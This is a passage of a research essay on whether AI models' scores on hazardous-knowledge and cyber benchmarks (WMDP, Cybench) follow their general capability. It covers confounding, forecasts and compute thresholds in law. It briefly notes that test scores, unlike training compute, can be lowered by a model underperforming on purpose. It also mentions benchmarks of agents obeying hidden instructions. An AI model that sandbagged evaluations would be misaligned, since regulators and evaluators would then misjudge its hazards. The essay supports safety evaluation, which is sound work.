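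The choice of models is a more serious limitation. They ranged from half a billion to 180 billion parameters, and almost any knowledge test would separate models that far apart in size. All 26 were open models released by early 2024. Ren and colleagues mostly left out closed models because their method uses the probability a model assigns to each answer, which is hard for outsiders to obtain. When they added GPT-4o and rescored the group, GPT-4o scored clearly higher than every open model. The main results therefore omit the systems that most worried regulators even at the time, and today's leading models are far more capable than GPT-4o.

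The relation appears to have been looser among those leading systems. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) gives WMDP chemistry scores for four closed models. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored 70% to 75%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. Claude's score matched that of Mixtral 8x7B in the earlier table, although Claude was a much more capable model. Refusals can't explain this, since the models almost never declined these questions, but differences in training data or in how each model responded to the prompt might. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) reduces the effect of the prompt by checking only which of the four answer letters the model assigns the highest probability as its first word, but this requires access that developers of closed models rarely give.

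Even a perfect test of hazardous knowledge would not measure the ability to use it. Ren and colleagues take their correlations to mean that a model's potential for weaponization rises with its capability, but a knowledge test alone can't show that. They also report results on a more practical test, the exploitation tasks in the security suite CyberSecEval 2. Those scores correlated more weakly with general capability, at 50% in size for chat models and 38% for base models, and the paper's description of the score leaves the direction of the correlation unclear. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports that Nova Premier correctly answered 48% of ProtocolQA's questions on laboratory procedures, while the weaker Nova Pro answered 34%. That gap was wider than the gaps between the two models on WMDP and other knowledge tests. If that pattern is general, a knowledge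 test would rank the two models correctly but understate how much more useful the stronger one would be in a laboratory.

### No repeat on newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the WMDP analysis on models from 2025 and 2026. Individual developers still report WMDP scores, but usually for only a handful of models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives chemistry results for four: 78.2% for GLM-5.3, 77.5% for GLM-5.2, 77% for Kimi K3 and 62.4% for Beam. With 408 questions, a score near 78% has a margin of error of about four points, so the differences among the first three are too small to rank them. Beam is clearly lower, but this score alone doesn't show whether it knows less chemistry than its general ability would suggest.

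The leading score is also only 13.5 points above GPT-4's 64.7% in 2024, although general capability has risen greatly since then. The two measurements may have used different prompts, but the small gain fits Ho and Berg's judgement that WMDP is largely saturated. Saturation would itself weaken any correlation among the best models. Anyone repeating the study now would need a harder test as well as newer models.

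The closest thing to a later replication, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), audits benchmarks of how AI agents behave, such as whether they carry out harmful tasks or obey instructions hidden in a document. One benchmark's correlation with MMLU fell from 0.85 across the first nine models to 0.16 across twenty. An apparent trade-off between two of the safety scores also disappeared, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models and 0.02 across eighteen. These results don't bear directly on hazardous knowledge, where a link with general ability is much easier to explain. But they show that a strong correlation across nine models is weak evidence of a real relationship, and many developers' reports include fewer than nine.

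### Whether training compute still predicts

In Ren and colleagues' data, compute closely tracked the general capability score, with a correlation of 96.5% among base models. Their formula counts only pretraining, but this caused little error for the models of early 2024 because pretraining made up most of their training compute.

Pretraining compute, estimated by multiplying parameters by pretraining tokens, doesn't include reinforcement learning. In this later stage of training, the model attempts problems, often thousands of times, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Two models built on the same base can therefore have the same pretraining compute and very different abilities. One could add the operations used in reinforcement learning to the total, but there is no reason to expect each of them to raise a score as much as an operation used in pretraining.

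The best-known case of training compute ranking two models in the wrong order comes from OpenAI. Epoch AI has judged that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and weaker model. One reversal does not eliminate a correlation across dozens of models, but this one occurred between successive flagship models from one company, which is the sort of comparison a regulator has to make.

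Run-time compute also complicates the comparison, because a model such as GPT-5.4 has several scores, depending on how long it works on each question, but only one figure for training compute. This would probably affect WMDP less than a test of planning or programming, because many WMDP questions test factual recall, and a model that hasn't learned a fact gains little from longer reasoning. A scoring method that uses only the first letter of the answer would miss any such gains.

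Better methods also lower the compute needed for a given score. If each year the same score took a third of the compute it took the year before, a model that needed 10^25 FLOP would need about 1.1 × 10^24 two years later. Compute could still predict scores very well among models released in the same month, but the same amount of compute would produce a more capable model every year.

How fast this happens depends on the skill. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses results from about 7,000 open models on six ordinary benchmarks to estimate the best score developers can realistically reach with a given amount of pretraining compute, however they train the model afterwards. It fits an S-shaped curve that 98% of models should fall below, then checks the curve against models from the following period. At 10^24 FLOP, for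 example, the curve reaches 56% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 54% on the hardest MATH problems.

On four of the six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and the graduate science questions of GPQA, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. That is a loose tolerance, because an error of two points could mean that twice as many models as expected beat the curve. A flat line that ignored compute also did fairly well on later models, with an average calibration error of 3.6%, compared with 2.2% for the curve. In mathematics, however, the attainable score for a given amount of compute kept rising.

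Zhang and colleagues also compared base models with the curve. The base models were already close to it on MMLU-Pro but fell well short in mathematics and instruction-following, so later training contributed much more to those skills. WMDP is more like MMLU-Pro than a mathematics competition, so pretraining compute may remain a reasonable guide to hazardous knowledge for longer than to hazardous skills that need extended reasoning. This is an inference by analogy, because Zhang and colleagues tested no hazardous benchmark.

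All of this is hard to check for the leading closed models. Their developers generally publish neither the number of parameters nor the number of training tokens, and the compute formula needs both. Outsiders can sometimes roughly estimate compute from the hardware a company had and how long it ran, but many closed models of 2026 have no reliable public figure. Even among the open chat models of 2024, Ren and colleagues could find or calculate compute for only four in five.

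### Legal thresholds in FLOP

The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but a provider whose model exceeds it can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can classify models below it as posing systemic risk. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Both laws count the compute used for training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning, but not the compute a model uses when it answers.

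Ren and colleagues found a 91% correlation between compute and WMDP biology scores, but as far as public figures show, every model in their study was below the EU threshold. Llama-3 70B, among the largest training runs in the sample, used about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP by their formula. The correlation therefore gives only limited support for such rules, because it cannot show whether models just above the threshold score higher than those just below it, or how much the most heavily trained models differ from one another.

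The WMDP scores also don't support setting the EU threshold at 10^25 FLOP rather than somewhere else. Zephyr, with 7 billion parameters, answered 63.7% of the biology questions correctly, compared with 82.2% for GPT-4. Even if Zephyr had been trained on 10 trillion tokens, its training would have taken about 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly one twenty-fourth of the EU threshold. Models that no compute threshold covers therefore have much of the knowledge that WMDP tests. Either such models already deserve attention or, more plausibly, WMDP is too easy to show where the danger begins.

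Unlike test scores, compute is something a developer can calculate before training starts, and a model cannot lower it by underperforming or refusing to answer. A precautionary rule also needs only a limit that few models below the compute threshold will exceed, not an accurate prediction for each model. Zhang and colleagues estimate something close to that limit. Compute could therefore be a first filter before the hazard tests, much as Vanschoren proposes for general scores.

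Even in this modest role, the threshold must be updated as training methods change, and how quickly it becomes outdated may differ by hazard. If the pattern in ordinary benchmarks carries over, a fixed FLOP threshold will become outdated slowly for hazards that depend mainly on what a model knows, and faster for those that depend on long reasoning or practised skill. Biological hazards depend more on knowledge, and cyber attacks more on reasoning and skill, so a single threshold for both will probably become outdated for cyber first.

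## Why correlations across models overstate the link

Most of the correlations described so far come from samples that mix old models with new ones, or very small models with very large ones. In such a sample, two unrelated skills can correlate strongly because newer and larger models tend to be better at both. An invented example in which developers release four models a year shows the effect of release date.

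| Release year | General scores of the four models | Hazard scores of the same models |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10, 10, 20, 20 | 10, 20, 10, 20 |
| 2024 | 30, 30, 40, 40 | 30, 40, 30, 40 |
| 2025 | 50, 50, 60, 60 | 50, 60, 50, 60 |

Within any one year the correlation is zero, so a model's general score doesn't help predict whether it is more hazardous than other models released that year. Yet the Pearson correlation across all twelve models is 0.91, because both scores rise by 20 points a year. Without the 2023 models, it falls to 0.80. Release date is a confounder, a variable that is linked to both scores and makes them rise together.

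### Controlling for release date

A partial correlation measures how closely two scores agree after the analyst removes the part of each that follows a third variable. To control for date, the analyst fits a straight line from release date to each score and correlates the two sets of residuals. The same result follows from three ordinary correlations:

partial r = (r_HG − r_HD × r_GD) / √((1 − r_HD²)(1 − r_GD²))

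Here H is the hazard score, G the general score and D the release date. The product r_HD × r_GD is the correlation that the shared trend would produce by itself.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the hazard and general scores correlate at 0.90, the general score correlates with date at 0.90, and the hazard score correlates with date at 0.85. The shared trend alone would produce a correlation of 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765. The partial correlation, which controls for date, subtracts this from 0.90 and divides the remaining 0.135 by √(0.2775 × 0.19), or about 0.230, which gives about 0.59. Each score therefore accounts for 81% of the variation in the other before controlling for date, and about 35% of the remaining variation afterward.

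The invented link with release date is realistic for general scores. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) builds its own capability index to track the price of AI services. Across 757 models, that index has a rank correlation of 0.88 with release date. It also correlates at 0.93 with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but the paper concedes that almost any competent measure of capability would pass such checks.

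A partial correlation is also less certain than it looks. The usual way to find its 95% confidence interval is to convert r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 4) when there are n models and one control. With ten models, z is 0.67 and its standard error is 0.41. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives an interval from about −0.13 to 0.90, so the data are consistent with anything from no relation to a very close one. The uncorrected correlation of 0.90 would have a narrower interval, from 0.62 to 0.98. With 26 models, the number of chat models in Ren and colleagues' study, the same partial correlation would have an interval from about 0.25 to 0.80.

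Researchers make the same kind of correction elsewhere in machine learning. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) compares how well fine-tuned language models do on different sets of unfamiliar data. A model that does well on familiar data will probably do well on all of these sets, so the paper controls for performance on familiar data before calculating the correlations between scores on the different sets.

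### Epoch's correlation matrix

Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between every pair of benchmarks in a set of 15, chosen so that each pair had at least five models in common. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. Epoch's page also gives the number of benchmarks as 17 and in one place swaps the two category medians. The count and the order of the medians used here match Epoch AI's newsletter.

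A mathematics test therefore predicts the ranking on a programming test almost as well as it predicts the ranking on another mathematics test. Epoch warns that the range of release dates strongly influences these figures, so they don't show that a hazard test must also follow general capability closely. One of its benchmarks, the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI autonomy, covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test would put those two models in the same order. Fiction.liveBench, a test of reading comprehension, covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking can differ more from those of other tests.

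Epoch also warns that many of the correlations are based on few models, which were not chosen at random. With five models, two unrelated tests would show a rank correlation of 0.70 or more about one time in nine.

Epoch's matrix does not correct for release date, but *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) does so on similar data. Zhu used a July 2026 snapshot of the public leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. In that snapshot, 96 entries, each a model at one reasoning setting, had scores on all twelve benchmarks he chose. The largest of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks shared, and release date accounted for about half the variation in models' scores on that factor. After Zhu removed the linear effect of date from every benchmark, the factor's share fell to 59.6%.

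A strong general factor therefore remained, although the size of the drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. Removing a straight-line trend may also leave some confounding, since progress on many benchmarks follows a curve. When Kearns controlled for model size, the average rank correlation between 19 reasoning tasks similarly fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Neither study included a hazard test, but if hazard tests behave like ordinary ones, correcting for date or size should lower their correlations noticeably without removing them.

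### Narrow ranges and saturated tests

Sampling only frontier models tends to lower the correlation rather than raise it, because such models have similar general scores. Suppose hazard and general scores correlate at 0.90 across all models, but the general scores of frontier models have only a third of the full spread. If the same regression line and the same scatter around it apply to both groups, the correlation among frontier models will be 0.57. The general score still predicts the hazard score to within the same number of points, but there is less variation in hazard scores to predict.

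The loose relation between WMDP scores and general capability among leading closed models in 2024 is hard to interpret, because some of the looseness could come from the models' narrow range of capability. Studying only models released in the same few months removes most of the confounding from release date, but it usually narrows the range of capability too. A low correlation could then mean either that the skills are unrelated or that the models are too alike. Comparing the scatter in score points, as well as the correlations, helps to tell these apart.

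Saturated tests also lower correlations among the best models. In Amin's data, the five best models at programming are within 1.3 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified but spread over 9.1 points on GPQA Diamond, the science test. A harder programming test might separate them. Saturation is easy to miss in a sample that includes old models, because their low scores can keep the overall correlation high even when the test no longer distinguishes the newest models. A test that nearly every model fails has the same problem, with scores bunched at the bottom of the scale.

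### Related models

The usual confidence intervals treat every model as an independent observation, but developers release families of models that share data, methods and sometimes a base model. A correlation of 0.80 across 20 independent models has a 95% interval from 0.55 to 0.92. If the sample were instead four near-copies of each of five models, the correct interval would be closer to the one for five independent models, from −0.28 to 0.99.

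The resemblance between related models is substantial. *PhyloLM* (2024) used a method from genetics to measure how closely open models were related, then used those distances to predict their benchmark results. The distances accounted for about 48% of the variance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a question wrong, they are more likely to choose the same wrong answer if they share a developer or base architecture. Hardy and colleagues use the term "pseudo-replication" for counting related models as independent, and warn that it makes results look more precise than they are and biases them towards the families with the most models.

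Including related models in a sample can raise or lower the correlation. Amin's correlation between programming and science was 0.72 across all developers but above 0.87 within each developer that had at least four models. Pooling lowered the figure because it mixed developers that lean towards science with others that lean towards programming. Repeated entries for the same model may also have hidden part of the general factor in Zhu's data. When he kept one entry per base model, the factor's share rose from 74.5% to 90.2%, and the drop after correcting for date grew from 14.9 to 24.1 points.

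### Few shared models and filled-in scores

Two benchmarks may each have scores for many models but share only a few. Amin had 34 models with both programming and science scores, but only nine of them also had a score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Among those nine, programming and science correlated at 0.65, with a 95% interval from about −0.02 to 0.92. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites advice to use at least ten models when measuring agreement between benchmarks. The paper used 15, which gives a standard error of about 0.27 if the true rank correlation is near zero. With an error that large, two unrelated tests could produce a correlation of 0.5 by chance.

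Analysts sometimes avoid this problem by estimating the missing scores, and the estimates can be quite accurate. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest. The median error was below 15% of the true score on 35 of 49 benchmarks. But such estimates leave out whatever is specific to the hazard test.

Estimating missing hazard scores from general scores can greatly inflate the correlation. Suppose ten models have both scores, correlated at 0.60, and an analyst fills in the hazard scores of ten more from the straight line that best fits the first ten. If both groups have the same average and spread of general scores, the correlation across all 20 will be 0.73, even though nobody has tested the added models for the hazard. The interval around the correlation will also shrink, because the calculation treats the estimates as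 observations. It is safest to calculate the correlation only from models that took both tests.

### When the hazard test is part of the index

A general index that includes a hazard test correlates with that test partly because the test's scores feed into the index. The ECI is fitted to dozens of benchmarks, and its correlations with those in Epoch AI's matrix ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. Epoch notes that strong correlations are expected because every benchmark in the matrix is an input to the index. These inputs include METR's time horizons, so the problem affects at least one measure of autonomy.

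How much this matters depends on the number of benchmarks. The table assumes that every pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.73, Epoch's median, and that the index is a simple average of standardised scores.

| Benchmarks in the average | Correlation of one benchmark with the full average | Correlation with the average of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| 15 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| 41 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

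Circularity adds a lot to the correlation in a small index and very little in a large one. Most of the gap between Epoch's 0.73 and 0.90 probably arises because an index averages out noise in individual tests. But the ECI is not a simple average, and many models have scores on only a few of its benchmarks. For a model with four scores, one of them from the hazard test, the first row is a better guide than the last.

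The remedy is to refit the index without the hazard test. Zhu did this for four benchmarks of professional and agent work, withholding each in turn. Among models not used to fit the predictions, a simple average of the other eleven benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in the withheld scores. But that average still included the other professional and agent benchmarks, so the result does not show how well academic tests alone would have predicted the scores. The equivalent for a hazard test would be to remove every test of the same hazard from the index.

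### When controlling for date removes too much

Release date is a proxy for everything that improves over time, including training compute, data and methods, and much of that improvement is general capability itself. If general capability raises hazard scores, correcting for release date also removes part of the relation under study. Zhu says his own correction removes real progress along with any effect of date itself.

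Controlling for date can greatly lower the correlation between general capability and hazard scores even when date has no separate influence on the hazard. Suppose hazard scores depend only on general capability and random noise, and general capability correlates at 0.90 with both the hazard score and date. The hazard score will then correlate with date at 0.90 × 0.90, or 0.81, and the formula gives a partial correlation of 0.67. The earlier example gave 0.59, which is not far below that, so most of the drop there could have come from removing a genuine relation. Errors in the capability index would lower the partial correlation further, because date would then carry information about a model's true capability that the index had missed.

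Zhu's results give some reason to think that a general index reflects more than the passage of time. Release date and model scale together explained 46% of the variation in the withheld scores, while the average of the other benchmarks explained 77%. Date and compute are harder to separate from each other, since later models also tend to be larger.

The raw correlation is more useful to a regulator who expects general capability to keep rising and wants to know whether hazard scores will probably rise too, as long as developers keep improving both. It helps little in deciding which of two models released in the same month needs closer testing, even when it is high, as the twelve models in the first table show. The partial correlation is more useful for that decision.

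### What makes a coefficient credible

A credible study would report the raw and partial correlations together, with the number of models and the range of their release dates. It would use one entry per model at a stated reasoning setting, exclude the hazard test from the general capability index, and leave missing scores blank rather than estimate them. A scatter plot would show whether a few old models produce most of the correlation and whether the best models have reached the test's ceiling. The result should also hold when any one developer's models are removed.

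The interval for a correlation needs to account for related models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) does this in testing whether models made in different ways fail on different tasks. It compares 38 models in 703 pairs and calculates partial rank correlations that control for capability. Pairs that share a model are not independent, so the paper computes its interval by repeatedly resampling models rather than pairs. A study of hazard scores could resample developers or base models in the same way.

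None of these checks shows that training a model in one skill improves another. Epoch AI points out that benchmark scores would look much the same whether models had one deep ability or many separate ones. To distinguish these possibilities, a developer could train one copy of a model on, say, ordinary programming, leave another copy unchanged, and test both for a dangerous capability. Li and colleagues did the reverse when they removed hazardous knowledge from Yi 34B and tested its general capability. Its overall MMLU score barely changed, even though scores on hazardous knowledge and general capability correlate strongly across models.

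## Predicting a hazardous score and measuring lead or lag

A correlation summarises how a group of models has scored. To assess a single new model, a tester needs a predicted hazard score and a way to judge how far the actual score departs from it.

### Observational scaling laws

An ordinary scaling law predicts performance from training compute. Fitting one requires a family of models that differ only in scale, but most families have only three to five members. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) pooled many families. They assumed that all models share a few underlying capabilities and that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those capabilities. If so, results on benchmarks that are cheap to run can replace compute as the predictor, and the method can also be used on closed models.

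Their main data covered 77 base models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks, which ranged from general knowledge and common sense to mathematics and programming. The first principal component (PC1) accounted for nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together for about 97%. PC1 is roughly an average of all the benchmarks. The second component leans towards mathematics and programming, and the third mainly reflects programming. To predict a model's result on a harder task, Ruan and colleagues fitted this curve:

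predicted error = h / (1 + exp(−(b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃ + c)))

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's scores on the three components, and accuracy is one minus the error. The weights b and the constant c are fitted to the results of models already tested on the harder task. The ceiling h, between 0.8 and 1, allows for answers that a weak model gets right by luck. In most fits h was 1. With that value and a single component, the equation gives the same S-shaped curve as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

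The main test was whether results from weak models could predict those of strong ones. Ruan and colleagues fitted most of their curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2 7B (8.4 × 10^22 FLOP) and checked them on the other 30. Earlier researchers had called four of the tasks, including unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers, emergent because models seemed to jump from near-random answers to good ones. With more models in the sample, the jump became a steep but smooth curve, and the component scores predicted it much better than compute did. Ruan and colleagues also published their curves in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions mostly held, though the one for school mathematics without step-by-step reasoning was somewhat off.

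Agent tasks are closer to hazard tests, but there is less evidence on them. Ruan and colleagues withheld the top tenth of models on two agent benchmarks, which left only three results to predict: GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one, and GPT-4 on the other. The predictions were close, even though they were fitted to much weaker models. Programming had a large weight in the predictions, which were most accurate with two or three principal components. PC1 alone, the nearest equivalent to a general index, predicted less well. A forecast of cyber skill may likewise need both a general score and a programming score.

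Kearns's alternative method outperformed principal components on unseen tasks. Kearns attributes part of the difference to principal components ignoring measurement error and therefore fitting the chosen benchmarks too closely.

Ruan and colleagues did not predict scores on any hazardous tasks. For an expensive hazard test, their most useful finding may be that 12 well-chosen models gave nearly the same curves as all 47. But some of the 12 would have to succeed at part of the hazard test, because a curve fitted only to scores near zero could start rising at almost any point.

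### A forecast for Cybench

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) applied similar methods to Cybench, a test of cyber skill with 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four security competitions. The paper also forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified and on RE-Bench, which tests research engineering in machine learning.

The paper first compared six ways of forecasting a benchmark score. Each starts from either training compute or release date, and either predicts the score directly or first predicts a general capability measure and uses that to predict the score. The two capability measures are PC1 and Elo, a rating that the website Chatbot Arena calculates from users' votes between two models' answers.

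For the backtest, Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 open models by release date into four groups. They tested each method on the second, third and fourth groups in turn, each time after fitting it to all the earlier groups. The table shows the typical (root mean square) error in percentage points on six ordinary benchmarks. It counts only frontier models, meaning those that no earlier or less heavily trained model had beaten.

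| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Predictions from release date had less error when the researchers first forecast a general capability score and then used it to predict the target benchmark score. In a separate test across all the models, they used each model's actual general score instead of a forecast. The error was 6.8 points with PC1 and 8.0 with Elo, compared with 10.2 with compute and 14.6 with release date. They excluded the target benchmark when calculating PC1, so PC1 did not already include the score it was used to predict.

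An error of eight points is small enough to show roughly where the frontier will be, but it could easily put a model on the wrong side of a safety threshold. Some of the test periods were only two months long, so the backtest is weak evidence about forecasts a year ahead. A single hazard test may also be harder to predict than a broad benchmark. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* found overall performance across many tasks moderately predictable from compute, but Pimpale and colleagues report that performance on individual tasks was not.

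For the actual forecasts, they predicted Elo from release date and then the benchmark score from Elo, since most leading models had an Elo rating but not a full set of benchmark scores. They ran 17 models on Cybench with a simple set of tools and a limit of 50 messages. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 20% of the tasks. From these results, they forecast a January 2026 score of 55% for models with this basic setup ("low elicitation") and 66% for models with the best publicly known setups ("high elicitation"). They expected the high-elicitation score to reach 90% around December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029.

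Elo was only a rough guide to cyber skill, even within their own data. GPT-4o mini had a slightly higher rating than the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (1274 against 1268) but solved 5% of the Cybench tasks, while Claude solved 15%. The ratings come from Chatbot Arena users voting for the answer they prefer, which may not come from the model that is better at breaking into a computer.

### How the forecast turned out

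Later Cybench results come from several sources with different setups. *Cybench Leaderboard* is a public ranking hosted at Princeton, and TakeoverBench tracks benchmarks relevant to AI takeover scenarios. A page titled *Cybench* reports Anthropic's own results, which cover only 35 of the 40 tasks because of limits in the company's testing infrastructure.

| Model | Released | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
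| o3-mini | January 2025 | 25% | *Cybench Leaderboard* |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 38% | TakeoverBench |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 55% | TakeoverBench |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 89% of 35 tasks | *Cybench* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 100% of 35 tasks | *Cybench* |

The forecasts were too low. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the low-elicitation figure about three months early, if its setup was comparable. Claude Opus 4.5 passed the high-elicitation forecast of 66% by a wide margin, since it would have scored 78% on the full set even if it had failed all five missing tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 35 tasks in every trial two months before the interval for reaching 90% began. But it would have scored 87.5% if it had failed the other five, so these results don't quite prove that it had passed 90% on the full benchmark.

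The score rose 34 points in the two months between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, but the two scores come from different sources. Some of the rise probably reflects different tasks, tools or token budgets.

Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecast might be too low, because it left out the gains from letting models reason for longer before answering. They also had to extrapolate most of their curve, since none of the models they tested had solved more than a fifth of the tasks. Ho and colleagues describe a related problem in fitting their general index. When nearly every model scores close to zero on a new benchmark, the fit tends to overestimate the benchmark's difficulty. Predicted scores for later models are then too low, so those models seem to be ahead in the domain when the test was just easier than estimated.

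When a model's cyber score exceeds its forecast, cyber skill may have grown faster than general capability, or general capability may have grown faster than expected and raised the cyber score too. Ho and colleagues found that a September 2024 forecast of their general index would have been slightly too low over the following year, probably because reasoning models arrived just then. To separate the two explanations, evaluators need to predict the cyber score from the general score that the model actually achieved.

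### From a residual to a lead in months

The residual is the actual score minus the predicted score. Suppose a model has a general index of 155 and takes a hazard test with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.15. The ECI equation predicts a score of 1 / (1 + exp(−0.15 × 5)), or 68%. If the model scores 80%, its residual is 12 percentage points.

Running the equation backwards turns this into a lead on the general scale. The capability that matches a score p is

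C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / a

where D is the difficulty and a the slope. For a score of 80%, C is 150 + 1.386/0.15, or about 159. The model does as well on the hazard test as a typical model with a general index of 159 would, so it leads its own general capability by about 4 points. If the best models gain 15 points a year, that is worth 3 to 4 months of general progress.

A lead in index points is easier to compare across tests than a residual, because the same residual corresponds to different leads on different parts of the curve. A model with a general index of 165 has a predicted score of 90% on this test. If it scores 97%, its residual is only about 7 percentage points, but its domain estimate is 173, which gives it a lead of 8 index points, twice that of the first model. Near the top of the scale, a few lucky answers can therefore look like half a year of progress.

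A lead expressed in months also depends on the assumed pace of progress. The ECI's two anchor models are 20 points apart on the ECI and 0.84 units apart on the scale used by Ho and colleagues. Converted at that ratio, Ho and colleagues' estimates of the leading models' progress come to about 8 ECI points a year before April 2024 and about 16 after it. A 4-point lead equals six months at the earlier pace and three at the later one. Ruan and colleagues instead use the compute that a Llama-2 model would need to match the model in question, which avoids assuming a pace but is harder to interpret.

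Small tests make any such lead uncertain. If the hypothetical hazard test has 40 tasks, as Cybench does, a score of 80% means 32 successes. A 95% interval for the model's underlying success rate runs from about 65% to 90%, which puts the model anywhere from 1 point behind to nearly 10 points ahead on the capability scale. A 12-point residual could therefore be due to chance. An average over several similar tests, or over several models from one developer, is much better evidence.

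The data behind Epoch AI's index contain residuals of this size on ordinary tests. In one version of the data, seven model settings had a general index between 139.9 and 140.9 and a score on the mock school mathematics competition. The index predicts nearly the same score for all seven, but their actual scores ranged from 60% to 78%. The three lowest were all Claude models, which fits other data in which Claude is weaker in mathematics than its general score suggests. The competition is one of the index's inputs, so the residuals would probably be a little larger against an index that left it out.

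### Epoch's domain-specific index

Epoch AI's domain-specific ECI does this calculation for several benchmarks at once. It keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general fit and discards the models' general capability estimates. It then uses the index's original fitting method to find the capability that best matches each model's scores on the benchmarks in one domain, such as mathematics or software engineering. Finally, it rescales the results to the same two anchor models.

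According to Epoch, a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 performs as well in mathematics as a model with a general index of 160 would, but less well in other areas. The 5-point gap understates the difference between mathematics and other areas, because the mathematics benchmarks also count towards the general index. If they made up about a third of that index, the model's level on everything else would be roughly 152.5, which is 7.5 points below its mathematics index.

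A model needs scores on at least two benchmarks in a domain to get an estimate. Epoch calculates a 90% interval by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a random sample of the model's benchmark results, with repeats allowed, and refitting the capability to each sample. It usually draws ten samples for each of 1,000 plausible sets of difficulties and slopes, and the interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the resulting 10,000 estimates.

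This procedure has little data to resample when there are only two benchmarks. Suppose one benchmark alone implies a capability of 157 and the other implies 161. A quarter of the draws contain the first benchmark twice, a quarter contain the second twice, and half contain both. Apart from uncertainty about the benchmarks themselves, the interval runs from 157 to 161. If the two benchmarks agreed, the interval would be very narrow, even if both overestimated the model's capability for the same reason.

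The cyber index is a partial exception because it has added benchmarks and a separate fit. The general index shown beside it still comes from the published fit, so any gap between the two also reflects their different fitting methods. The cyber fit may also become outdated when Epoch updates the general index.

The most serious limitation, which applies to every domain, is that Epoch's method makes each domain index rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so it cannot show whether a domain is improving faster over the long run. Suppose, for example, that general capability rises by 15 points a year while cyber skill rises by 30 on some true scale. Scores on cyber benchmarks will then climb twice as fast, relative to general capability, as they would if the two rose together. Because the true scale is unknown, the fit gives those benchmarks slopes twice as steep. When Epoch then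 converts scores back to capability, the steeper slopes cancel the faster growth, and the cyber index rises by 15 points a year. Fixing the two anchor models at 130 and 150 in every domain has a similar effect.

The index can still show differences between models. If one developer's models consistently score 5 points higher in cyber than in general capability, while a competitor's score 5 points lower, the rescaling largely preserves that contrast. The index can also show a one-off jump, such as a model that scores far above what its general capability predicts, or a model family that moves from below its predicted scores to above them. But a constant gap between a domain index and the general index over several years is no evidence that the two abilities have grown at the same speed.

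### General capability, past trend and human experts

A claim that models are "ahead" in a domain can mean ahead of any of three baselines, and the same score can be ahead of some and behind others. Suppose the hypothetical model with a general index of 155 scores 60% on the hazard test instead of 80%.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability now | 68% | Behind by 8 points | Is this model worse or better at the hazard than its general score suggests? |
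| The domain's own past trend | 50% | Ahead by 10 points | Is the hazard growing faster than it used to? |
| Human experts | 40% | Ahead by 20 points | Can the model match the people who have this skill? |

Comparing a model's hazardous score with its current general capability shows whether a regulator relying on the general index would have misjudged the model, and so whether the model needs closer testing than others with the same index. The comparison does not measure how dangerous the model is. If general capability accelerates and hazardous capability keeps pace with it, models will become dangerous sooner even though none of them shows a lead.

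The domain's own past trend matters most for planning. A government that expected models to reach a certain cyber score in 2027 needs to know if they are about to reach it in 2026, whatever the cause. This comparison requires the same test, run in the same way over several years, and even then a change of trend is hard to detect. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress in general capability, their method wrongly reported an acceleration 38% of the time. Comparing Cybench scores with their forecast is mainly a comparison with the past trend, because the forecast extrapolated past progress in Elo and the past relation between Elo and cyber scores. Converting a lead over the trend into months should also use the domain's own rate of progress rather than the general rate of 15 points a year.

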